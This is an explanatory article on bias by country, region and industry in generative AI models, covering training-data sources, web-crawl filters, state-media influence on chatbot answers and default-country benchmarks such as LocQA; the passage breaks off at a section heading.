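# Bias by country, region and industry in generative AI models: sources, measurement and mitigation

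## What it means for a model to be biased by country, region or industry

Bias by country, region and industry is the tendency of generative AI models, the systems behind chatbots and image generators, to favour some places, populations or parts of the economy over others. A chatbot may, for example, assume that anyone asking about income tax lives in the United States, answer moral questions more like a Dutch person than a Pakistani person, or rate a software company above a mining company with the same accounts. *The silicon gaze* (Kerche, Zook and Graham, 2026) put 20.3 million queries about places to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and found that its choices tended to favour richer and more Western places. Calling any of this bias requires saying what the model should have done instead, and people disagree about that at least as much as they disagree about the measurements.

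### How developers build a text model

A text model starts as a very large set of random numbers. Developers have it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in existing text and adjust the numbers to make the right answer more likely, over trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which continues a piece of text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage of training for a family of open models. The base models were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and similar material, then on smaller, more selective batches of mathematics, code and long documents. Training the larger model took about 56 days, of which about 47 were spent on the base model. So such a model learns most of its associations with places like Lagos or Lyon before it is trained to behave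 like an assistant.

Post-training is all the training that follows the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example prompts and the answers they want. In preference training, people (or a model that predicts people's choices) mark which of several answers are better, and training makes answers like those more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for attempts that score well, often on an automatic check such as whether a sum is correct. The result is an instruction-tuned model, the kind the public uses.

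The order of training stages varies. Ettinger and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning first, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. For their largest model, the K2 Team (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, trained five specialists by reinforcement learning, merged them, and finished with supervised fine-tuning. They also used roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, through which the biases of the models that generated it can pass into the next base model.

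Post-training can increase or reduce a model's bias, because the people who write example answers and rate outputs bring their own national backgrounds and opinions. Reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes" (*What Broke & Why*, 2026), so if a model never offers a Ghanaian example, raters can't reward one. Still, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) found that harmful gender stereotypes in OpenAI's models of the time were roughly 3 to 12 times less frequent after reinforcement learning than before it. That result doesn't show whether bias by country shrinks in the same way.

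The last layer, the system prompt, involves no training. It is a block of standing instructions that the company running a product usually places before the user's message. It can set a tone, supply the user's location or rule out topics. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, included a commitment never to intentionally use system prompts in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity. That commitment does not cover system prompts that bias answers by accident.

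### From prompt to picture

A typical image generator today has three parts, which *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade, 2026) describes. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers. A denoising network starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by those numbers. A decoder converts the result into pixels. To train the network, developers add noise to captioned pictures and have the network predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this procedure in detail. The network therefore learns to make "a wedding" look like the pictures that people captioned as weddings. Because the same prompt produces a different picture from each starting noise, researchers need many images per prompt to identify a tendency.

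Commercial systems commonly add a language model that first rewrites the prompt to fill in what the user left out, which is very often the country. In one example from Abdulrahman and colleagues, "a cherry tree in winter" becomes a tree with bare branches, light snow and no blossoms. That is accurate for Hokkaido or Vermont, but in northern Thailand the wild Himalayan cherry flowers in winter.

OpenAI has used the same step to counter bias. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card*, on a 2023 model, reported that the people in early test images were mostly white, young and female, and that the company had tuned the rewriting to ask for more varied people. Newer systems tie language and pictures together more closely. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode in ChatGPT Images 2.0 that can search the web and reason about a short prompt before drawing.

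More reasoning about the prompt does not necessarily reduce bias. Park, An and colleagues (2025) compared six image generators in *Aligned but Stereotypical?* and found stronger demographic skews in the two that read prompts with a full vision-language model than in the four with simpler text encoders. They traced part of the skew to built-in system prompts. For the prompt "A farmer", the language model inside one of those systems used male words all ten times, and all ten pictures showed men.

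### Bias as distance from a baseline

*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) uses "bias" to mean deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral or legal. This sense is older and more neutral than the everyday one, which implies an accusation. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, whose book is discussed in *Bias* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), adds that the deviation must be systematic. A coin that lands heads in six of ten throws may be fair, but one that lands heads 60% of the time over ten thousand throws is biased. AI researchers call the standard a baseline, meaning the distribution of answers, or the treatment, that a study counts as unbiased.

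Whether a model counts as biased can depend on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose someone asks a model 100 times to "name a country known for its food". In the table, the model's answers and the survey results are invented for illustration, while the population shares are real but approximate.

| Country | Model's answers out of 100 | Equal shares among 195 countries | Share of world population (%) | Share of people naming it in a survey (%) |
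|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 55 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 40 |
| Japan | 20 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 15 |
| France | 15 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 15 |
| India | 6 | 0.5 | 18 | 6 |
| Mexico | 4 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 8 |

Whether the model names India too often, too rarely or as often as it should depends on the baseline. India's six mentions are about twelve times its equal share, a third of its population share, and exactly the number expected from the survey.

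Park and colleagues measure bias as the distance between the observed shares and equal shares, scaled so that 0 means an even spread and 1 means the same answer every time. With N options, observed shares p and equal shares u = 1/N, the score is ‖p − u‖ / √(1 − 1/N). The score depends on which options are counted: the invented tally scores about 0.61 if all 195 countries are included and about 0.46 if only the five in the table are. An equal baseline is appealing for pictures of botanists by gender, since nothing in the prompt calls for a man. It is hard to defend for national cuisines, because few people would want Tuvalu to come up as often as Italy.

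Population shares are a suitable baseline for checking who appears at all, and researchers also use them to check their own test material. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) compared BOLD, a collection of prompts for testing models, with US figures and found that 1.3% of BOLD's prompts about race concerned Hispanic people, who make up 18.7% of the reference population.

Comparing a model's output with real-world frequencies shows whether the model describes the world as it is. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether each attribute appears in a model's descriptions of a group significantly more or less often than it does in that group in reality. However, real-world frequencies include the results of past unfairness, and a model that matches them perfectly will repeat those results. The evaluator also has to specify which population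 to use, since a survey in Mexico City would fill the last column of the table differently from one in Milan.

If Italy is the most common human answer, a model will be right most often if it always answers Italy. Each answer is sensible on its own, but across millions of users the model never names another country. Whether that is a fault depends on whether one judges each answer separately or all of them together.

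Some studies define bias without reference to real-world data. *Relative Bias* (2025) compares models with one another, which can identify an outlier but not a bias that all of them share. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a refusal to choose as the unbiased answer. Its prompts set up a choice between, for example, equally talented football teams from Spain and India, and a model scores as biased whenever it picks one. In tests from mid-2024, GPT-3.5 picked a side in 95 cases out of 100 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25. The score is better evidence of willingness to guess than of regional preference, because it does not depend on which side the model picked. A model that picked at random every time would get the worst possible score without favouring either side.

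### What a model can treat unequally, and how

A baseline also depends on who or what the bias affects. Often it is a place, as when a model describes Bolivia or ranks cities by safety. Sometimes it is a person from that place whom the model is judging, such as a job applicant or a borrower. It may also be a user in a particular place who wants help. When it is an industry or a company, the bias is called sector bias, which means that the model judges businesses differently and the evidence it is given does not justify the difference.

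Eloundou and colleagues distinguish "first-person" fairness, which is fairness to the user, from "third-person" fairness, which is fairness to someone whom the system ranks or screens. They point out that people may use chatbots more to write their own CVs than to screen other people's. The distinction matters for geography because a user's country should often change the answer, whereas a loan applicant's country of birth should usually make no difference to the assessment. Someone in Nairobi who asks how to file a tax return needs Kenyan rules, and a model that gives every user identical American advice serves most of them badly. A model's default country is the one it assumes when the prompt names none.

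The faults also differ in kind. Factual errors, such as outdated population figures, become bias when they affect some countries more than others. A stereotype applies a generalisation about a group where it does not belong, even if it is accurate on average. Many people in Niger farm, but a model that makes every Nigerien character in its stories a farmer is stereotyping. Value bias is a systematic lean towards some populations' moral, social or political views on matters that facts cannot settle, such as divorce or obedience to parents. Unequal treatment means giving different decisions or a different quality of help in cases that are alike in every relevant respect.

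Correcting one of these faults may not correct the others. A model could get every statistic about Nigeria right and still unfairly reject Nigerian applicants. Another could treat all applicants alike but answer every moral question from a Californian's point of view.

### Discrimination, and true statements about poor countries

Of these faults, only unequal treatment can amount to discrimination in the legal sense, and only some of it does. *Bias and Discrimination in AI* states that bias can contribute to discrimination without necessarily leading to it. Broadly, the law applies when an employer, landlord, lender or similar body disadvantages people because of a protected characteristic, such as race or national origin, without a lawful justification. Many legal systems also cover rules that look neutral but disadvantage one protected group more than others. A stereotype or a factual error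 is legally relevant mainly as the reason for such a decision. A gloomy paragraph about Chad is not discrimination in this sense, and neither is a preference for technology shares over mining shares, even a poorly judged one.

Treating groups differently is sometimes lawful. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) lists exceptions in US law for characteristics that a job genuinely requires, for national security, and for measures that remedy past discrimination. In one of the paper's test cases, a synagogue hiring an executive director to plan its policies may restrict its search to Reform Jews. Asylum law even requires officials to consider where people come from and what they face there.

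Wang and colleagues use such cases to argue that much bias research pursues the wrong goal. They judged that 32 of 37 earlier fairness tests for language models gave models better scores for ignoring differences between groups. Ignoring these differences also leads to mistakes, as when Google's Gemini suggested the English actor Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China. They propose separating descriptive questions, which have a factual answer, from normative ones, which depend on values that the tester should state openly.

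That separation explains why a true statement about a poor country is not in itself bias. Average income in Burundi is far below that in Switzerland, and a model that omitted this or understated the gap would fail anyone trying to understand either country. The baseline for a factual question is the truth. A model is biased when it applies the fact where it is irrelevant, for instance by doubting a Burundian accountant's qualifications, or when it only ever mentions poverty in connection with Burundi. In the second case, every sentence could be accurate and the bias would lie in the selection of facts.

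### Paired tests, surveys and model judges

The standard way to measure unequal treatment is a paired test, in which researchers write two prompts that differ in one detail, such as the name of a country or company, and compare the answers. The design comes from social science. Eloundou and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment in which fictitious job applications with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than applications with distinctly Black-sounding ones. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single pair is weak evidence and researchers repeat the comparison many times.

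Averaging across models can hide bias. If one model refuses more requests about country A and another refuses more about country B, the two gaps can cancel out, so the average shows little or no bias. *PowerBench* (2026), a paired-prompt comparison of 24 models, therefore reports both a signed figure, which shows any lean the models share, and an unsigned figure, which shows how far they lean regardless of direction.

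Researchers usually measure value bias by giving a model questions from a cross-national survey and finding which country's answers are closest to the model's. One such survey is the World Values Survey, which repeatedly polls nationally representative samples on moral, social and political attitudes.

Both methods can produce more text than people have time to read, so researchers often use a model judge, a language model that classifies another model's answers. Its labels need checking against human ones. Eloundou and colleagues found that their judge's labels closely matched those of human raters for gender stereotypes but matched less well for racial ones, which is a reason for caution when using a judge to score answers about nationality or origin.

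## How training text favours some countries and governments

Developers train base models mostly on text from the web, and some countries put far more text online than others. Web archives copy only part of this text, and developers' filters then discard more pages from some regions than from others. Governments also influence what people publish about them, especially where they control the press.

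### Whose pages reach the archive

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages run by a non-profit organisation. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that it holds over 300 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion a month. The archive leaves out pages that require a login, so it misses much of social media. Each month the crawler fetches a roughly random sample of addresses from a database that Common Crawl's engineers built from a defunct search engine, site maps and crawls of known sites. It does not follow links to addresses outside that sample, so sites missing from the database are left out of the archive.

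*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of models' language skills, lists each language's share of a March 2026 web crawl next to its number of speakers, including second-language speakers. The last column below divides the share by the number of speakers.

| Language | Share of crawl (%) | Speakers (millions) | Share of crawl per 100 million speakers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.06 | 1,500+ | 2.7 |
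| German | 5.98 | 135 | 4.4 |
| Japanese | 5.72 | 125 | 4.6 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 4.99 | 1,100 | 0.45 |
| Spanish | 4.66 | 560 | 0.83 |
| Czech | 1.15 | 10 | 11.5 |
| Indonesian | 1.10 | 200 | 0.55 |
| Arabic | 0.65 | 370 | 0.18 |
| Nepali | 0.053 | 32 | 0.17 |

Czech has about 65 times as many pages per speaker as Arabic. Russian is missing from the table, but *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 6.5%, which would make it the second-largest language in the archive. Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, have about 0.0001% each.

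English's share of web pages depends on how one counts pages in more than one language. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) sampled 71 crawls and found that 35.9% of pages in the latest crawl were only in English and another 25% combined English with another language, so English appeared on about three in five pages.

An archive's language mix can also differ from the web's. W3Techs, which surveys websites, found English on 49.5% of them in August 2026. *WWW STATE OF MULTILINGUALISM*, from the internet language observatory OBDILCI, estimates that English accounts for only 20% of web pages and Chinese for 19%. If that estimate is right, Chinese's share of the web is almost four times its share of the crawl, and its low figure in the table reflects which pages the crawler reaches more than how much people write in Chinese.

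Figures by country are rougher, because the only easy way to tell where a page comes from is the ending of its web address. Common Crawl reports that in 2026 European country endings such as .de and .fr accounted for 29.7% of pages, Asian ones for 8.9% and African ones for 0.6%, less than the 1.1% for the Czech Republic's .cz alone. Another 45% of pages had .com and .net addresses, which don't indicate location. These include most American pages and probably many African ones. Asian endings accounted for only 0.8% in 2015, and developers often pool crawls from many years, so their training sets still partly reflect the older pattern. In December 2024 Common Crawl began asking speakers of other languages to submit web addresses, to reduce the dominance of English.

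When companies don't publish their training data, researchers have to estimate its makeup indirectly. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) had each of several models generate 100,000 pieces of text and identified the language of each piece. English dominated the output. The method works only if a model's unprompted output resembles its training text, which is plausible but hard to check.

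These shares affect how well models work. Burkert and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between models' translation quality and the logarithm of a language's share of the crawl, though newer models are narrowing the gap.

A page's language also does not reliably show which country it comes from. A page in English may come from Lagos or Delhi, but the United States is more likely. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence on C4, a widely used training set that Google researchers made from Common Crawl, and reports that its English part is heavily skewed towards Wikipedia, patents and American news sites such as the *New York Times*.

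### What the filters remove

Raw crawls contain spam, menus, pornography and many copies of the same page, so developers filter them. A language filter keeps pages that a program identifies as written in the wanted language. A quality filter scores each page, often by its resemblance to text the developers trust, such as Wikipedia, and drops the lowest-scoring pages. Blocklists remove whole sites, or pages that contain certain words. Deduplication removes repeated text.

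*AboutMe* (2024) measured how nine common filters for English text affect web pages from different regions. It used websites on which people or organisations describe themselves, so that pages could be linked to places. Several filters gave low scores to pages from Asia. One language filter, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Most of the language filters favoured regions with a large English-speaking country.

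Some of the difference between regions has an innocent explanation. Language filters give lower English scores to pages that mix English with another language, and 29.2% of the East Asian sites fell into a low-scoring topic marked by words like "quality" and "equipment". But page topics did not account for the whole difference.

A 2.4-fold difference in removal rates can produce a smaller difference in the finished training set. If a filter removes 10% of Northern European pages and 24% of East Asian ones, a collection that started with equal numbers of each would end with 84 East Asian pages for every 100 Northern European pages. Several such filters would have a larger combined effect, but the measured differences are small beside the 65-fold gap between Czech and Arabic.

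Geographic bias also depends on the filter. *QuRating* (2024) used a language model's judgements of quality to guide text selection and found weaker geographic effects, with a mild preference for European sites when selecting for writing style. By contrast, *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) found that filters for image captions removed pages hosted outside the West at higher rates than Western pages.

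Blocklists and deduplication affect countries less directly. A blocklist removes pages that contain forbidden words, so its effect on a country depends on who wrote the list and in which language. Deduplication should reduce the weight of text that many sites reprint, such as syndicated news and official announcements, but only if the copies are similar enough for the software to recognise them. According to *Reflections and New Directions*, more than half the documents in several popular training sets had at least one duplicate.

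Publishers' own decisions probably matter too. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) counted pages from state media, meaning outlets that a state owns or funds, in FineWeb, a filtered training set of English web pages. State media supplied about 0.4% of pages in a 2013 crawl and 0.2% in a 2024 crawl, while the government-controlled share of those pages rose from 38.6% to 80.6%. These figures imply that controlled outlets supplied roughly 0.15% of all pages in 2013 and 0.16% in 2024, no real change given the rounding. Editorially independent state outlets fell from about 0.24% to 0.03%. The controlled share of state media therefore rose mainly because independent state outlets largely disappeared from the training set.

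### Scripted news in Chinese training text

Counting outlets misses government text that other sites repeat. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traces such text from Chinese newspapers into training data and then into the answers of commercial chatbots. Five of its six studies concern China, and the sixth compares 37 countries.

The researchers compared two collections of what they call state-coordinated media with the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training set drawn from Common Crawl. One collection has 530,694 articles that party and commercial newspapers published between 2012 and 2022, apparently from scripts issued by the central government. The other has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping. The researchers scored each pair of documents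 from 0 to 1 for overlap in five-word sequences and counted scores of at least 0.2 as matches. Two research assistants checked pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 85.6% of them involved copying, either from each other or from a shared source, and the other judged that 94.8% did.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the match rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. For documents about football or the weather, it was close to the overall rate. Only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, and the sites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer. Most matches shared only some passages with the originals, which may be why they remained in CulturaX after its makers removed duplicates.

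Using the same search method for both, Waight and colleagues found state-coordinated text in 1.64% of documents and text from Chinese Wikipedia in 0.13%, which makes state-coordinated text about 12 times as common. They also point out that 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site, but that comparison is less fair because it sets wording copied anywhere on the web against pages hosted in one place.

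CulturaX is public, but the training data of commercial models is secret, so the researchers tested those models for memorised phrases. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text, gave models the first ten words of each, and checked whether the continuation nearly matched the original. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, which was at least as high as their rate for the other phrases.

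The researchers estimated that the state phrases were less predictable than the ordinary ones, so guessing is unlikely to explain the result, even though official slogans are repetitive. The result is good evidence that the companies' training data contained this language. It is weaker evidence of how much the data contained, because models memorise only a small part of their training text, mostly the parts that recur.

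### Retraining a model on state media

To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the training of Llama 2 13B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. It suited the purpose because it had seen very little Chinese. They made three versions:

- one trained on scripted news;
- one trained on other state-controlled news that matched the scripted articles in topic, year and length;
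- one trained on ordinary Chinese web text from CulturaX, with the state-coordinated documents removed.

The researchers then gave every version the same post-training in English so that it could answer questions. They gave each version 144 political prompts about China, written in Chinese. For comparison, they used the original Llama with the same post-training but none of the extra Chinese text. GPT-4o compared each version's answers with the original's and chose the one more favourable to the Chinese government in each pair. If the extra text had no effect, a version's answers would be chosen about half the time.

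After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. All three kinds of text shifted answers in the same direction, with scripted news having the largest effect and ordinary web text the smallest. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web documents both answered yes. The version trained on unscripted state news answered that the system is a hybrid, and the version trained on scripted news answered that China is a democratic country.

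The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those that share written characters, and therefore tokens, with simplified Chinese. It was strongest in traditional Chinese, followed by Japanese and, to a lesser degree, Korean. The researchers therefore expected commercial models to answer differently depending on the language. If Chinese-language state media partly shaped a model's political answers, those answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

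### The same question in two languages

The first test, in late 2023, gave GPT-3.5 pairs of prompts that differed only in language. Nine research assistants compared the answers, with one answer in each pair translated so that they could not tell which had come from the Chinese prompt. They chose the answer from the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for other questions, which was no different from chance.

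A further comparison in spring 2024 covered more models and countries, and used models as judges. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. The larger model from each company had the larger gap. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea when prompted in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. Correcting the model judgements against a sample of human judgements made little difference.

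Researchers' questions can be more pointed than those users ask, so the team repeated the test with 822 Chinese prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all of which mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every model again answered more favourably in Chinese. In a sample of the political requests in WildChat, about half asked for help writing text such as school essays, and 30% sought information or opinions. If the same lean affects these texts, it can spread well beyond the user.

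### Press freedom in 37 countries

The finding might have applied only to China, which has an unusually large and well-organised propaganda system. For the final study, Waight and colleagues therefore chose 37 countries, from Turkmenistan and Vietnam to Norway and Denmark, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its official language. This restriction matters because a government may dominate what people write in Turkmen, but can hardly do so in Spanish or Arabic, which many countries share. The researchers gave four models 4,941 prompts about these countries, in English and in the local language, and compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index, which the campaign group Reporters Without Borders compiles.

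The less free a country's press, the more favourable the models' local-language answers were to its government, compared with their English answers. In the countries with the freest press, local-language answers were about as favourable as English ones or slightly less so. The pattern mostly held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language, although Claude 3 Sonnet was an exception with Chinese.

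The models in these audits date from 2023 and 2024, and companies have since replaced them several times. In 2026 the team reran the memorisation test, the Chinese–English comparison and the country comparison on newer models and published the results on a companion site. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers in the local language was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Despite two more years of model improvements and safety work, every newer model still answered more favourably about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed memorised phrases from both state media and ordinary web text at substantially higher rates than the earlier models.

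### Other explanations for the language gap

Even a strong correlation across countries cannot establish on its own that press control is the cause. Turkmenistan and Norway differ in many other ways, including how much people write online. Where a language has few web pages, official sites may supply a large share of them even without censorship.

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it publishes a great deal of consistent text in a scarce language largely confined to one country. A smaller study of vaccination schedules in more than 59 countries suggested that public health authorities affect models' answers in a similar way. The volume of official text could therefore explain some of the 37-country pattern, with press control making the pattern stronger.

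Speakers' real opinions are another possible explanation. People who write in Vietnamese may think better of Vietnam's government than people who write about it in English, and a model trained on freely written text would reproduce that difference. The Llama experiment gives this idea some support, because even ordinary Chinese web text made answers more favourable. But opinion does not explain the whole effect, since scripted articles had a larger effect than unscripted state news on the same topics from the same years. Ordinary Chinese web text is also an imperfect record of what people think, because censors have removed much of the criticism and official phrasing has spread to sites unconnected to the government.

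Safety training could also differ by language. A company might train a model to discuss governments critically in English but do less of that training, or teach more caution, in Tajik. To check whether models are generally friendlier in some languages, Waight and colleagues asked about the United States and China in the languages of the 37 countries, and the link with press freedom did not appear. This doesn't rule out post-training aimed at particular countries' politics, which nobody outside the companies can inspect. However, such training can't explain the result of the Llama experiment, because every version had identical post-training.

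Unlike the audits, the experiment changed the training text while holding later training constant, and the model's answers changed. It is the strongest evidence in this area that state media in training data can cause a pro-government lean.

The retraining experiment is much weaker evidence about how large the effect is in a commercial chatbot. The experiment added the state articles last, when new text has the most influence, whereas a commercial model's training data has them scattered among trillions of other tokens, and the model then goes through far more post-training. The 80% win rate also measures only how often answers became more favourable, not by how much. The team repeated the experiment on the newer Llama 3.1, but did not retrain a current model for the 2026 update.

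A government's control of the press can make chatbots favour it without anyone intending this. In UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*, Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers, says the findings are not evidence that AI companies set out to please these governments, or that the governments had chatbots in mind when they took control of the press. She adds that governments now have a reason to control the press with chatbots in mind.

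Comparing languages also misses bias towards a government when the bias is equally strong in every language. One example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that has to follow Chinese regulations. Waight and colleagues found its R1 model more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of their prompts, in both Chinese and English. In the 2026 update, DeepSeek's V4 Pro ranked first among nine current models for favourability to China in each language, and some of its English answers repeated official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy".

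## How fine-tuning changes which country a model assumes

A base model learns its first associations with countries from web text, and post-training can then change them. Some developers publish both the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model. Several groups have compared such versions to see which country each assumes by default, and found that post-training changes it. Their results point to different countries, partly because they asked different kinds of questions.

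A question such as "When does the tax year end?" reveals which country a model assumes, because the answer depends on the country. For most individuals the tax year ends on 31 December in the United States, 5 April in Britain and 30 June in Australia. A chatbot that doesn't know where the user lives can ask, list the dates for several countries, or assume one country and give its date. The language of the question narrows the choice, but a question in French could come from France, Haiti or the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

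### LocQA and the American answer

*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) presents LocQA, a test built at Google Research from 44 questions of this kind, on topics such as the drinking age, the emergency number, the shape of household plugs and the date of the constitution. Bilingual annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and found the correct answers for 49 locales. Each locale is a country paired with one of its languages, so the United States appears once for English and once for Spanish. The annotators avoided phrases like "your country" and words that would reveal the country. In Hebrew, for instance, they used the general word for a parliament instead of "Knesset".

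The researchers asked 32 models the questions, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with no instructions and no information about the user. A model judge recorded which countries' answers each response offered as correct. People who checked 80 of its judgements agreed with 92%.

The first measure, global bias, compares how often a model gives the US answer with how often that answer would be right anyway:

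B_US = P_obs − P_exp

P_obs is the share of questions for which the model's response includes the US answer. P_exp is the fraction of the language's locales whose correct answer matches the US one, averaged over the questions. Subtracting P_exp matters because the US answer is sometimes also the correct local answer. If someone asks about the drinking age in Indonesian and the model answers "21", that could be the American age or the Indonesian one, which is also 21.

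Here is a small example with four questions in Indonesian, which LocQA pairs with Indonesia and Malaysia. The model's responses are invented.

| Question | US | Indonesia | Malaysia | Model's response | Includes US answer | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking age | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | Yes | 1 |
| Emergency number | 911 | 112 | 999 | 112 in Indonesia, 911 in the US | Yes | 0 |
| Currency | Dollar | Rupiah | Ringgit | Rupiah | No | 0 |
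| Telephone code | +1 | +62 | +60 | +62 for Indonesia, +1 for the US | Yes | 0 |

The US answer appears in three of four responses, so P_obs is 0.75. It would be right by coincidence in one case out of four, so P_exp is 0.25 and B_US is 0.5. (If only one of the two countries had a drinking age of 21, the expected value for that row would be 0.5.) The score is high even though all four responses give an Indonesian user the right answer, because B_US measures how often America comes up rather than how often the model gets the user's country wrong.

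Across the 11 languages other than English, the real models included the US answer in 50% of outputs, against an expected 26%, which gives an average B_US of 0.24. Scores ran from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. Mor-Lan and colleagues sorted the American answers by what the model had done:

- **Intrusion** (17.5% of responses): the model gave the correct local answer and added the American one. Asked in Korean for "my" telephone code, one model listed the codes for Korea, the US and Canada, and Japan.
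- **Selection** (8.7%): several countries share the language, and the model chose an answer that was valid for one of them and also for the US. One model answered a Spanish question about the emergency number with "911", which works in Mexico but is wrong for Spain.
- **Erasure** (6.5%): the American answer replaced the local one. Asked in French when the constitution was signed, one model gave the date of the US Constitution.

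Most of the remaining American answers were also correct locally. Erasure, the clearest failure, affects about one response in 15. Selection is harder to interpret, because a model that gives "911" as the emergency number in Spanish may have been assuming Mexico all along, where the number is also 911.

A model can also get a low B_US by rarely committing to an answer. The judge found none of the listed answers in 18.2% of responses, and this share ranged from 5% to 51% across models. Models with a higher share of usable answers had higher B_US scores (r = 0.80). Excluding the responses with no match left the ranking of models broadly the same.

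Models sometimes give the US answer even when the prompt names another country. With prompts such as "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?", a larger share of the more accurate models' mistakes involved the US answer, though not necessarily a larger number.

### Which countries win within a language

The second measure, regional bias, concerns countries that share a language. For each country c:

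B_R(c) = P_obs(c) / P_exp(c)

A country gets a match whenever the model's response contains its correct answer, and P_obs(c) is its share of all matches. P_exp(c) is the share it would get if the model favoured no country. To calculate P_exp(c), the researchers give each country one point per question, or m points if m countries share its answer, because a model picking countries at random would give that answer m times as often. A score above 1 means that the model over-represents the country.

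Suppose a model answers three questions in English, and only three countries count:

| Question | US | Britain | Australia | Model's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking age | 21 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Emergency number | 911 | 999 | 000 | 911 |
| Currency | US dollar | Pound | Australian dollar | US dollar |

The US has two matches, and Britain and Australia have one each because they share the answer "18", so the observed shares are 2/4, 1/4 and 1/4. For the expected shares, the drinking-age question gives the US one point and the other two countries two points each, and each of the other questions gives every country one point. The totals are 3, 4 and 4, so the expected shares are 3/11, 4/11 and 4/11. B_R is 0.50 / 0.27, or about 1.8, for the US and 0.25 / 0.36, or about 0.7, for Britain and Australia.

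In Spanish, the models over-represented the US, Spain, Mexico and Argentina and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A country's score tended to rise by about 0.19 for each tenfold increase in its number of speakers.

Whether this is unfair depends on the baseline, which here treats every country as equal. Mexico has roughly 20 times as many people as El Salvador, but a slope of 0.19 would put Mexico's score only about 0.25 higher. If the baseline were the number of Spanish speakers in each country, Mexico would probably be under-represented.

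### Longer lists after instruction tuning

Mor-Lan and colleagues also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of about a dozen open models. They gave both versions three worked examples about neutral facts, such as 2 + 2, to show the base models the format. In every model family, the tuned models had a higher B_US than their base versions, but regional bias was mostly lower.

According to the researchers, instruction tuning teaches models to be helpful by covering several possibilities. A base model tends to give one local answer, while a tuned model lists answers for several countries and tends to use the US as the reference point. Listing several countries reduces the dominance of any one country within a language. The models whose lists grew most after tuning also had the largest rises in B_US, with a correlation of 0.95. The link between longer lists and lower regional bias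 was weaker (r = 0.47) and could be due to chance.

The 0.95 is less impressive than it looks, because B_US rises almost automatically as responses list more answers. It counts a response as American if the US answer appears anywhere in it, so adding answers can raise the score but never lower it. If a base model answers a Korean question with "+82" and a tuned model gives the codes for Korea, the US and Japan, the base model scores 0 and the tuned model scores 1, although only a third of the tuned model's answers are American. B_R uses shares, which largely avoids this problem.

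Still, a model that drew its extra examples evenly from the world's countries would seldom include the US, so the comparison is decent evidence that tuned models use America as the standard point of reference. It is weak evidence that tuning makes them mistake Koreans for Americans more often, which could be better tested by comparing erasure rates before and after tuning.

### CROQ and the preference for Japan

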